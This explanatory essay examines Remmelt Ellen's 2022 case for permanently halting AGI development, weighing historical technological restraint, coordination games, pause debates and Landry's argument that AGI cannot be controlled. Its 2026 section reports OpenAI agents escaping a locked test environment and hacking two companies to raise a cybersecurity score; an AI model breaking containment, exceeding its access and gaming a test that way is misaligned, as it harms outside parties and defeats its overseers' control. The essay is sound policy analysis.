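# Remmelt Ellen's case that stopping AGI development is hard but doable

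## What did Ellen post in 2022, and what belief was it answering?

*Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable* is a list of arguments and quotations that Remmelt Ellen posted on two internet forums on 24 December 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the work people do, across many fields. Ellen stresses that such a system would also learn and modify itself without human help. Several companies say they aim to build AGI, and many people who study its dangers think it could kill everyone. Most of them have worked on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want and avoid what harms them. Ellen thinks people should not build AGI and can still decide not to.

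Ellen argues for a halt, which would end AGI development with no planned restart. Writers on this subject often don't distinguish a halt from a pause, which would stop development until some condition is met, or a slowdown, which would lower its pace.

Ellen, who posts under the name Remmelt, helps to run AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams of mostly new researchers work on AI safety projects for about three months. The camp's funding appeal for its eleventh edition lists Ellen as coordinator of the projects on stopping or pausing AI. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, has different beliefs about AI risk. In a comment under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), a post by the two organisers, Linsefors explains that they had split one edition into two streams so that each could choose projects independently. Ellen also collaborates with the philosopher Forrest Landry and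 mentions more than ten attempts to summarise Landry's arguments that nobody could keep AGI safe.

The readers of the two forums were the people Ellen was criticising. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, founded LessWrong, a site about reasoning, in 2009, and alignment researchers use it heavily. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. The movement's donors pay for much of the research on AI risk. Ellen has since left the movement and, on the forum profile, objects to core members "leading technocratic projects with ruinous downside risks".

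### A reply to a friend

Ellen's list began as a private message to a friend in technical AI safety who was deciding on a next career step. The friend had shared the cruxes, the beliefs on which the decision depended. The first was that nobody can expect progress on AI to stop. Someone who takes the arrival of AGI as given can only influence what kind of AGI arrives, so alignment research looks like the obvious job and campaigning to restrict AI companies looks like wasted effort. Ellen compiled an answer, mostly from other people's writing, and pasted it onto the forums "with light edits".

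It became the second of four posts in the sequence *Why Not Try Build Safe AGI?*, which Ellen describes as copied from one-on-one exchanges with AI safety researchers. The first post argues against the hope that mechanistic interpretability, or reverse-engineering what happens inside a neural network, will make AGI safe in the long term. The third argues that people could more easily agree not to build AGI than live alongside AGIs that had to coordinate to stay aligned with humans. The last warns against assuming that some workaround for alignment must exist.

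Few readers responded to it. The list has 6 points and 11 comments on LessWrong, and 24 points and 2 comments on the EA Forum. (Points are upvotes minus downvotes, with more weight for established users.) That was still the best score in the sequence on both sites; the interpretability post has minus 3 points on LessWrong. Ellen has since drawn a larger audience on LessWrong. A 2025 post accusing Anthropic's leading researchers of being moderate accelerationists has 129 points. There are few later links to the list, including one in a January 2024 comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*.

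Under the first of the list's three headings, Ellen quotes Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, on the history of technological restraint, meaning institutions' decisions to delay, limit or give up technologies they could have pursued. Under the second, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that the world leaves most possible technologies unbuilt and that people can coordinate without anything like a world government. Under the third, "Founder's effects and techno-utopian bias", Ellen tries to explain why alignment researchers came to think of AGI as unstoppable.

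Ellen wrote the introduction, the headings and about 130 words under that third heading. The rest is quoted from Maas, Grace, the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru.

The list mostly argues that progress could stop, which doesn't fully answer the friend's prediction that it won't. Someone can accept every example of past restraint and still think a halt on AGI is very unlikely. Ellen acknowledges in the title that stopping is hard, but the list gives no estimate of the chance of success, and a career decision needs at least a rough one.

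### Founders and recruits

According to Ellen, the key founders of the alignment community are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, each of whom had previously founded a techno-utopian organisation. Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted using technology to take people beyond their biological limits, and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute. Ellen says both men leaned towards believing that technological progress is inevitable, that more advanced technology is good, and that people can control technology well enough to keep it from harming society and the ecosystem. People who liked these ideas were more likely to join the community, and membership then reinforced the ideas.

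Ellen then criticizes the readers: "Frankly, we are acting exactly like the AGI researchers here." In Ellen's view, believing that progress toward AGI is inevitable lets people spend their careers on "interesting geeky technical puzzles" without feeling bad about it.

The organisations existed, and both men helped to found them. But the Singularity Institute was more than a forerunner of the alignment community. It set out in 2000 to build superhuman AI, then changed course to focus on the dangers of doing so. It later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's central organisations.

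The beliefs that Ellen attributes to the founders only partly match what they wrote. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom declines to call the growth of technological capability "progress" because nothing guarantees that more capability makes things better. He now says on his website that the Transhumanist FAQ, which he wrote with about a hundred collaborators, "feels like from another era". Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), published six months before Ellen's list, lists reasons why AGI will kill everyone. Neither man was telling recruits that advanced AI would turn out fine. Ellen's main disagreement with Yudkowsky is over whether alignment is impossible in principle, which Yudkowsky did not claim.

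Ellen offers no survey of what recruits believed when they joined or how their views changed afterwards. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, gives Ellen's account some indirect support. Asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, interviewees named insularity, too little independent thought and a historical neglect of policy as a route to safety. But there was no consensus, and another common answer was that the movement had advocated an unhelpful pause.

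### The techno-utopian approach

Ellen relies on Cremer and Kemp (2021) for the intellectual side of the charge. *Democratising Risk* criticises the academic study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and, on the usual definitions, anything else that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Both worked in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

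Cremer and Kemp call the field's most influential framework the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanism, as they define it, is the view that exploring posthuman ways of living is valuable. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that makes total well-being as large as possible, so adding happy people counts as a gain. Strong longtermism is the view that in some situations we may be obliged to choose whatever we expect to be best for the far future. The numbers involved are enormous. They cite Bostrom's estimate that descendants who turned celestial bodies into computers could run some 10^38 simulated conscious beings per century in our supercluster of galaxies alone.

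If the best future needs the most advanced technology, then failing to reach that technology is an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom's typology counts permanent plateauing as one. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of sustainable, equitable human life without major technological progress would fall into the same class as extinction by nuclear war. On this view, a permanent halt on AGI would look like a disaster almost by definition. Cremer and Kemp also quote Bostrom's warning that without technology "our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil".

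Cremer and Kemp describe an "ideal type", a simplified pattern that real authors match to varying degrees, and they grant that many works using the approach don't endorse every part of it. They argue that its values are rare, citing a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. But they add that rarity doesn't show whether the values are right. Ellen's excerpts leave these qualifications out.

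The criticism from Cremer and Kemp that matters most for Ellen is that, in the techno-utopian approach, hazards seem to arise "naturally and apolitically" from technology that advances almost by itself. They write that scholars rarely examine who drives the development or why, and that key texts treat stopping it as very difficult, undesirable or impossible. Those texts instead recommend differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones come first. Cremer and Kemp doubt that steering technology this finely across the whole world is easier than a plain ban.

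They acknowledge that some writers have better reasons than crude determinism, such as that military and economic competition selects for powerful technologies, or that a ban might be possible but a poor use of limited effort. They reply that the practical result is the same, since all of these writers set aside the option of stopping. This seems too quick, because one argument could be wrong and the other right. The competition argument depends on whether rival states can make and verify agreements, while the worry about limited effort depends on how much a campaigner achieves compared with an alignment researcher.

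Cremer and Kemp's best evidence is in a footnote that Ellen does not quote. Scholars of existential risk who won't consider stopping AI are often quite willing to stop or delay dangerous biological research, which would make no sense if technology were unstoppable. Bans may be more feasible in biology, but Cremer and Kemp had yet to see a convincing argument that they are. They suggest that scholars treat the two differently because AI is central to the techno-utopian vision of the future, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not. The footnote shows that the same people who call technology unstoppable make exceptions. But AI may still be harder to ban, because it promises far more money and military advantage than those experiments do.

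### What Bostrom's conjecture implies

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which Cremer and Kemp cite and Ellen repeats, is the closest thing in this literature to a formal statement of inevitability. Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He argues that neglecting a capability only delays it, because even if nobody funds the direct route, general advances in instruments and understanding keep making that route easier until a tiny effort is enough or somebody gets there another way.

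This conjecture is much weaker than the claim that AGI is coming whatever anyone does. It gives no dates, so a fifty-year halt would be consistent with it. Bostrom also says that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it, and that his general view of technology is compatible with denying any strong version of inevitability.

He also lists ways the conjecture could turn out false. In one, a capability depends on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though other research continues. A successful permanent ban on AGI would be such a case, so citing the conjecture as proof that the ban must fail would be circular. Still, the reasoning behind the conjecture is a problem for Ellen in particular, because it applies much more to a halt than to a pause. If general progress keeps making AGI cheaper to build, the people enforcing a ban have to stop smaller and smaller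 groups indefinitely.

Critics of *Democratising Risk* thought it habitually treated Bostrom's conditionals as recommendations. Cremer (2021) announced the paper on the EA Forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, which described 28 drafts, more than 20 reviewers, and senior scholars who feared that criticising central figures would cost them funding. Several funders replied that it would not. One commenter objected to how the paper treated another Bostrom essay, which discusses global surveillance as a remedy if technology makes the devastation of civilisation very likely. The commenter wrote that Bostrom had argued only from that "if". Cremer answered that what mattered was how readers perceived the work, and that Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. Both points seem fair, and they also apply to the completion conjecture, because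 a community can come to read a careful conditional as "it's coming anyway".

A commenter called Rubi made the most sustained criticism. Rubi found the paper poorly argued because it took on too much, and complained that it ignored the obvious counterarguments, especially the case for differential development. Rubi also asked whether none of the reviewers had been able to supply one. Cremer replied that the paper was meant to point out open questions, much as a research agenda does, and that little peer-reviewed evidence supported differential development as a cornerstone of policy. Rubi answered that pointing out unanswered questions and doubtful assumptions is how one argues against something. I think most readers would say Rubi won that exchange, though it added no support for differential development.

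Another commenter offered a different explanation for the belief in inevitability. Technology brings economic and military advantages, they argued, so it is hard to imagine the United States, China and Russia all forgoing it without some form of global governance. People who doubt that such governance will appear therefore treat AI progress as inevitable and look for other solutions. This reasoning doesn't require transhumanist beliefs. One admirer of the paper, who had worked on existential risk for five or six years, said they had never felt drawn to strong longtermism or transhumanism.

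### Why build what you fear?

Ellen closes the list with Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR a year after her ouster from Google. In a tweet that Ellen reproduces, Gebru asks people who call AGI the biggest existential risk why they are building it. She writes that their argument seems to be that if they build it, "it will be the good kind". That argument depends on AGI being inevitable. A careful builder may be better than a careless one if somebody will build AGI regardless, but otherwise the careful builder is adding to the danger. Each company that justifies its work by pointing to its rivals also gives those rivals the same justification.

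Gebru is an awkward ally for Ellen, however. She writes of AGI, "whatever that is", and in DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) she complains that people have elevated AI to a superhuman level that makes it seem "both inevitable and beyond our control". DAIR later built a zine, *"AI" Is Not Inevitable*, around that sentence. Gebru sees the idea of superhuman AI as part of the mistake, while Ellen takes the prospect of such machines seriously and wants to prevent them.

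The story about founders doesn't fully fit Yudkowsky, whose techno-utopian past did not commit him to the view that nobody can stop AGI. In March 2023 an open letter, with 1,125 signatories by Business Insider's count, called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky thought this was too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and said that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of such runs. He hardly thought this likely, since he wrote that such a policy change would feel like a miracle, but he still asked governments to make it. His essay came three months after Ellen's list, though, and is little evidence of what ordinary members of the community believed in 2022.

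They may well have absorbed the assumption from one another. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a later EA Forum post, reflects its writer's impression, after a twelve-week AI safety course, that some circles treat the arrival of AGI as "axiomatic". The writer found only during a final review that others had made the same objection years earlier.

Even if Ellen is right about all of this, the belief that AGI is inevitable may still be true, because people sometimes pick up true beliefs for bad reasons. But if a community attracts people who already share an assumption, a thousand members who hold it provide little more evidence than the first few did. Ellen's friend therefore could not settle the question by noting that most colleagues took AGI for granted. The belief in inevitability needs evidence about what has happened when people tried to hold back technologies that somebody badly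 wanted.

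## Do past restraint and coordination show that AGI could be stopped?

Ellen took the historical evidence from two essays whose writers claim less than Ellen does. Matthijs Maas published *Paths Untaken* (2022) on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, and reposted it on the EA Forum as *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published two days before Ellen's list, argued that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down after giving the idea little thought.

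Maas ends the passage Ellen copied by advising readers to be slightly more optimistic about restraint. In the next sentence, which Ellen left out, Maas warns that none of this shows that restraint on AGI is desirable, easy or wise. Maas also says in a disclaimer that restraint is "not yet my view" of the right strategy. Grace tentatively favours slowing AI down, which for Grace includes cutting funding, moving researchers to safer projects, and halting some kinds of work until people are confident the work is safe. But Grace writes that people probably won't avoid AGI forever.

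### How often people hold back

Maas's cases are a strange mixture. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. For centuries English investors built no mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In a later comment Maas said the survey had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis.

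Maas thinks that even a long list of cases of restraint is an undercount, because researchers can only count documented cases. People remember new weapons and broken arms treaties better than machines that nobody built. When they do remember an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

That is a fair point, but the survey also has the opposite error, because some of its candidates have little to do with caution. France abandoned hovertrains because of conflicts of interest among state elites. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation. Maas grants that motives are hard to separate, and finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". Estimating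 how often restraint works would also require counting the technologies that people tried and failed to hold back, which neither Maas nor Grace does.

Grace's list is more useful for judging AGI, because it contains only technologies that Grace guesses are valuable and that people have drastically slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. It includes nuclear energy, gene drives, human cloning and geoengineering. Grace adds that much smaller obstacles can delay a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

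### Did the technology come anyway?

Grace cites the biologists who worked on recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different organisms. In 1974 they agreed to suspend some experiments, and in February 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California, they replaced the moratorium with guidelines that still prohibited certain work. Ellen wants AGI development stopped, whereas this was a pause, in a small field whose leaders largely knew one another. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

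In the longest delay that Grace describes in any detail, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In 2025 there was still no licensed vaccine. So one agency can hold back something valuable for decades, even when the delay does great harm. But vaccine makers need regulators' permission to test their products on people and to sell them, while AI companies need no comparable licence to train a model.

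Human genetic engineering is probably Grace's best example. Many countries barely pursue it, even though it might make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to abstain. When a scientist in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, the Chinese authorities imprisoned him. However, edited children would take about twenty years to grow up, so a country that abstains loses almost nothing to its rivals in the meantime, whereas a company that decides not to build a better AI model can lose customers within months.

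Nuclear weapons are a weaker precedent for stopping AGI than they look. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. That restraint limited how many countries got the bomb after it already existed, whereas people who think AGI could kill everyone need to prevent the first AGI from being built.

Two of Maas's cases concern AI itself. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. Maas also suggests that early investment in symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules, may have delayed neural networks by decades. Both delays ended because better chips eventually made the neglected approach cheap, which broadly fits Bostrom's reasoning about neglected capabilities. Clancy, who writes about research on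 innovation, lists a related argument for inevitability, that inventors can probably discover the same regularities in nature by many paths.

The Tokugawa shogunate's ban on firearms lasted much longer, about 250 years according to Maas. But Japan had largely closed itself off from foreign rivals, while AGI developers have many competitors.

Maas names several features that seem to have helped people hold back on their own: a long wait for an uncertain payoff, with no profit along the way; control of the technology by a single institution; and public aversion. Maas judged in 2022 that these were absent or weaker for AI, and the profit motive has grown since. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row and boasts of a $30 trillion potential market. Companies can sell each model they build on the way to AGI and use the proceeds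 to help pay for the next.

Maas also writes that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. Verification is one difficulty, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one doing permitted work from the outside. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count, so a pause on the biggest models has some chance of working. Counting chips wouldn't be enough for a permanent halt, which would also have to catch ever smaller groups.

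### Coordination without a treaty

Grace argues that people coordinate all the time without a strong treaty or a world government. Many people who call a halt impossible think AI could only be held back by one of these, because they are picturing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking an agreement whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if everyone kept it. In Grace's examples, almost nobody eats sand, because it is bad for the person eating it, and almost nobody wears Victorian dress in the street, even among those who find it more beautiful, because it would be weird. A norm can survive even when few people accept the reasons for it, if those who fail to enforce it are shamed as well. Governments with similar interests can also pass similar laws without signing anything.

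The sand example works only if everyone can see that it is sand. Grace acknowledges this, saying that if AI is bad for each individual, spreading good information might be enough to stop people from building it. But a chief executive who puts the risk at 2% and expects to become enormously rich doesn't see building AI as bad for them personally.

Grace uses simple games to show how much the incentive to race depends on the danger. In an ordinary arms race between two players, each player can spend 1 unit to build weapons, and a player who has more weapons takes 10 from the other. Each player should then build, whatever the other does. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, in which case each player loses 10. One player's average payoffs are then as follows.

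| | The other passes | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player passes | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. If both expect restraint, neither gains by building, and nobody has to enforce anything.

Whether this holds depends on how dangerous AI is. If *p* is the chance of destruction and Grace's other numbers stay the same, the payoff from building alone is 9 − 20*p*, so a player gains by doing it unless *p* is above 45%. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%, which would leave the players in a plain arms race. Extinction is surely much worse than losing an arms race, though. If it is counted as a loss of 100 for each player instead of 10, the threshold drops to about 8%. Grace stresses that all these parameters are made up, and the exercise mainly shows that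 restraint depends on what the builders believe about the risk and how much they care about it.

### Would selfish people take the gamble?

A commenter under Ellen's list argued that the public would not support restrictions, however high people thought the risk was, because AI might bring a singularity, a transformation so good that it outweighs everything else. The commenter wrote that people are more or less rational and mostly selfish, so even a 1% chance of a singularity would be enough to sway them. The commenter therefore recommended small steps that require little sacrifice and provoke no backlash, such as interpretability research.

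To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rest of an ordinary life is worth 1 and a life after the singularity is worth 1,000. If building AGI now brings a 1% chance of the singularity and a 99% chance of death, the gamble is worth 10 on average, ten times as much as an ordinary life. A selfish person who cares only about averages should take it. Few people would accept a 99% chance of death on any terms, which suggests that the commenter's model of people is wrong.

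Even if the model is right, it leaves out the option of waiting. If ten more years of research would raise the chance of success from 1% to 10%, and the selfish person has a 90% chance of living that long, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 90, plus the value of those ten years. The chance of success would only need to rise from 1% to a little over 1.1% for waiting to be the better choice. Someone old or ill, with a 40% chance of surviving the decade, would need it to reach 2.5%.

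This answers the commenter but doesn't help Ellen much, because the same selfish person should oppose a permanent halt. Never building AGI is worth 1 to that person, which is less than gambling on AGI now and far less than waiting to build it. A permanent halt is better only if the chance of a good outcome stays below one in a thousand however long people wait. Ellen's reason for thinking it would is the separate claim that nobody could ever keep AGI safe.

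Ellen's reply to the commenter made a different argument, that people chase prestige and profit even when this harms what they care about in the long run, and that some technology leaders will go ahead for their own benefit while promising the world wonders. That may well be true, but it makes stopping AGI look harder. Ellen also made a large concession under a list that calls stopping doable, writing that slowing AI's advance by more than half in the next few years was "highly improbable".

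### Would waiting make AI safer?

Waiting is worthwhile only if the odds of a good outcome improve in the meantime. Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that they would get worse. Researchers learn to align AI by testing ideas on real models, and a pause would have confined them to systems no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. As evidence, Belrose cited the years before 2020, when the field had little to experiment on and, in Belrose's view, mostly produced theories that failed.

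Belrose also worried that most proposals for a pause would stop companies from training stronger models but let chipmakers keep improving their chips. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will be 16 times as great after a ten-year pause and 256 times as great after twenty years. Lifting the pause all at once could then cause a sudden jump in what AI can do. Belrose thinks that almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from jumps like this, because they leave people no time to notice and correct mistakes.

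The argument about GPT-4 is weaker now, because a pause that began today would leave researchers with far stronger models to study, probably enough to keep them busy for years. The argument about chips is better, but it applies to a pause that leaves chipmakers unrestricted and ends abruptly. Grace's suggestions for slowing AI include restricting the supply of computing power. Ellen's halt would have no planned end, and so no planned jump in capabilities, but keeping it enforceable would almost certainly require restricting hardware too.

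Belrose would object even to a worldwide pause, arguing that any global government able to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. This objection is stronger against a halt than a pause, since a halt would have to be enforced indefinitely. How serious it is depends on how much the enforcers would have to inspect. Keeping track of a few hundred large data centres seems compatible with a free society, while searching every university and office for forbidden software does not.

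One participant in the debate replied that Belrose was partly agreeing with others. The participant wrote that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce it, even if most parties agreed to one. The participant added that without some kind of assurance, others would have no reason to believe a company or country that announced it was halting alone.

### If the others carry on

Belrose expected countries outside a pause to try to leap ahead of those inside it. This is the most common objection to restraint, and Grace has several answers. One is that people who say "we can't slow down because of China" overlook what China could do. If the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China could propose that both slow down, and it might be useful to tell the Chinese this.

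Another answer comes from a spreadsheet model in which two developers divide their effort between making AI safe and making it powerful. Grace sets the chance of doom from unaligned AGI at only 7%, and assumes that the rival works only on power and that half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. Under these assumptions, the more careful developer should put all its effort into safety and let the rival win, though most people would guess that it should race. Getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than a chance of coming first. Grace admits that such models probably aren't very good, and claims only that it isn't obvious whether to speed up or slow down.

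Ellen returned to the objection in March 2026. *If 'bad guys' don't pause, do you?* asks readers to write a policy, based on eight premises, for an AI company whose chief executive wants to be one of the good guys. Several premises make the usual case for racing, which is that reckless developers will carry on whatever happens and that a careful company that falls behind loses its power to make the most advanced AI safer. But Ellen adds that the reckless developers will learn from the careful company and catch up sooner than they otherwise would, and that if anyone builds an existentially unsafe version, everyone dies.

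Ellen doesn't supply the policy. If all eight premises are true, racing brings the disaster closer and pausing alone doesn't prevent it, so the company's best hope would be to campaign for rules that also bind its reckless rivals. Ellen hints at this by asking for a policy that the company can lobby for. A defender of racing would say the premises omit the possibility that whoever builds safe AGI first could use it to stop everyone else from building the unsafe kind. Many people in the race are counting on this, but Ellen thinks safe AGI is impossible.

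### What the companies proposed in 2026

Leading developers now talk openly about slowing down. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

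A week later, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison (2026), 1,324 people signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said in its own statement that the world will need to pace AI if its development accelerates too much "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

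Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he added that progress "will still seem fast". He rejects a halt because he thinks that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, which is the race objection. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on how people build AI, so whether to build it can't be the only question.

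The second essay came with proposals for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Parekh also reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

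For a rough comparison of these numbers with Ellen's concession, suppose a company produces a new frontier model every six months. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, 14 days would slow the company by about 7%, and 60 to 90 days would slow it by a quarter to a third. Halving its pace would take a six-month wait. The real effects would be smaller, since staff could do other work in the meantime. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the restraint to cost the company much.

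Karpf agrees with Ellen that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown than those trying to catch up. That is a reason for someone else to set the limits, though it doesn't make the proposal insincere or wrong.

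These proposals concern slowing AI down rather than halting it, and OpenAI's interruption of its training was only a pause by one company. But a halt would use some of the same tools. Governments that could check whether every large developer had slowed down could also check whether those developers had stopped, though nobody could do either in 2022.

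## Why does Ellen reject building safe AGI instead?

Ellen thinks that nobody will ever solve alignment and that only a lasting halt would therefore prevent the disaster. The 2026 proposals for slowing AI down mostly assume that developers can make AGI safe if they take more time. If that is true, a pause may be enough.

### A more powerful stranger

The friend who received Ellen's lists could not see how people would coordinate to stop AI without a world government and mass surveillance. Ellen replied in List #2 that aligning AGI would take more coordination than not building it.

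Ellen treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, the problem of getting an agent to serve the interests of the principal it acts for. Here the agent is the AI and the principal is all of humanity. Ellen sees arms races and the sale of harmful technology as problems of the same kind, and people haven't solved those. AGI would add an agent much more powerful and more alien than any human, whereas people share an evolutionary history and need much the same things to live. Ellen concludes that if people can't stop a few reckless groups from building AGI, controlling a mass of self-learning hardware and code is "definitely out of the question".

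This doesn't follow, because failing to prevent a technology doesn't guarantee failing to control it. Leaving AGI unbuilt requires every capable group to hold back for as long as the halt lasts, while aligning it might require only one developer to solve a technical problem, without first settling humanity's other conflicts. People could not agree to forgo nuclear weapons, but they have avoided using them in war since 1945.

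The developer would still have to decide whose wishes the AGI follows and find a way to keep the next developer from building an unsafe one. Ellen fairly says that a beneficial AGI that takes over the world raises more questions than it answers, but those questions are about who should hold power. Ellen's conclusion depends on AGI being uncontrollable even by a competent builder whom nobody opposes, and Ellen mostly assumes this in List #2.

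### Are most problems unsolvable?

List #3, *Why not to assume on prior that AGI-alignment workarounds are available*, tries to shift the burden of proof. Ellen argues that most engineering problems people could specify by combining things they want are impossible to solve, and that people forget this because they mainly hear about problems engineers solved or are still working on. Ellen adds that few safety researchers have looked for theoretical limits on control, and that long effort doesn't guarantee success. People spent centuries trying to square the circle and build perpetual motion machines before others showed that both were impossible. Landry calls aligned AGI a "Perpetual General Benefit Machine".

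The first argument depends on how one counts the problems. A random combination of wishes is probably impossible, but engineers don't choose their projects at random. One could just as well presume that a problem is solvable until somebody finds a law of nature or a theorem that forbids it. We can't learn much about alignment in particular from either presumption. Ellen writes that none of the reasons in the list is conclusive.

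The historical examples also support Ellen's case less than they seem to. A commenter under a later essay pointed out that people had understood the impossible problems well and had solved easier versions of many of them. Anyone with a ruler and compass can get as close as they like to squaring the circle, though nobody can do it exactly. Computer scientists proved that a database spread over many machines can't always be both consistent and available when the network between them fails, but engineers still went on to build useful ones. So it matters a lot whether safety from AGI requires perfection or only a low enough risk. Ellen says a low enough risk would do, but thinks nobody could guarantee even that.

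### How machinery might evolve

Ellen gives the main argument in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023) and credits all of its technical content to Landry. The essay defines AGI as "self-sufficient learning machinery", meaning standardised artificial parts that learn, maintain themselves and replace themselves without human help. Such machinery would have to run mines, chemical plants and chip factories. An AI that did most office work but relied on human-run factories for its chips would not qualify, so the argument doesn't directly show that building one would be fatal. Ellen expects competition to push companies from that kind of AI towards self-sufficient machinery, because machines would be cheaper than workers at every stage.

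Ellen claims that nobody could guarantee that this machinery's chance of killing everyone stays below some acceptable limit. Ellen also makes the stronger claim that, given enough time, the chance approaches certainty. Landry's reason for the stronger claim is substrate-needs convergence, the idea that machinery gradually comes to produce whatever conditions its physical material needs. Ellen went through the reasoning again in October 2024, in a commentary on a press release by the protest group Stop AI.

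The argument begins with three claims about variation, all of which seem right. Parts wear out, replacements are never perfect copies, and a learning system changes its own code.

Ellen next argues that selection will make some components more common, whether or not anything intends this. These are the components whose effects on the world help keep them running or get more of them made. His example is *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reproduces in the cat. In the same way, stray pieces of code or hardware might take over the abilities of a much more intelligent system. Such selection occurs wherever copies vary and some get copied more than others, but its strength depends on who decides what gets copied. If a central planner has each part made to a fixed design and scraps any that deviate, little variation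 is left for selection to act on. Ellen argues that no planner could maintain this level of control, so the selection step depends on his later claim about control.

Ellen then says that the conditions that suit machines would kill people. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and Ellen says hardware also needs low oxygen and little water, while people need to stay near room temperature all their lives. These examples show that the two sets of needs differ, but Ellen offers little evidence for the further claim that they hardly overlap. Chip factories already create harsh conditions inside sealed equipment while people live nearby. Machines might do slightly better on a planet without oxygen, but the argument works only if the advantage is large enough for selection to remake the whole planet.

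The fourth step concerns the limits of control. Ellen uses a definition from Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in which system A controls system B if A can influence B to reach A's goal states. To keep itself safe, an AGI would have to sense its surroundings, model them, simulate the effects of its parts, compare those effects with some standard, and correct whatever went wrong. Ellen argues that each stage misses something, and that tiny changes that no sensor detects can grow into large ones, as they do in weather.

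Ellen is right that control is always incomplete, and that the real question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. But Ellen doesn't estimate either amount, and treats the question as settled because control signals would be a tiny subset of all the physical signals in the environment. A tiny subset can be enough, as with a thermostat, which keeps a room warm while tracking almost nothing about the air in it.

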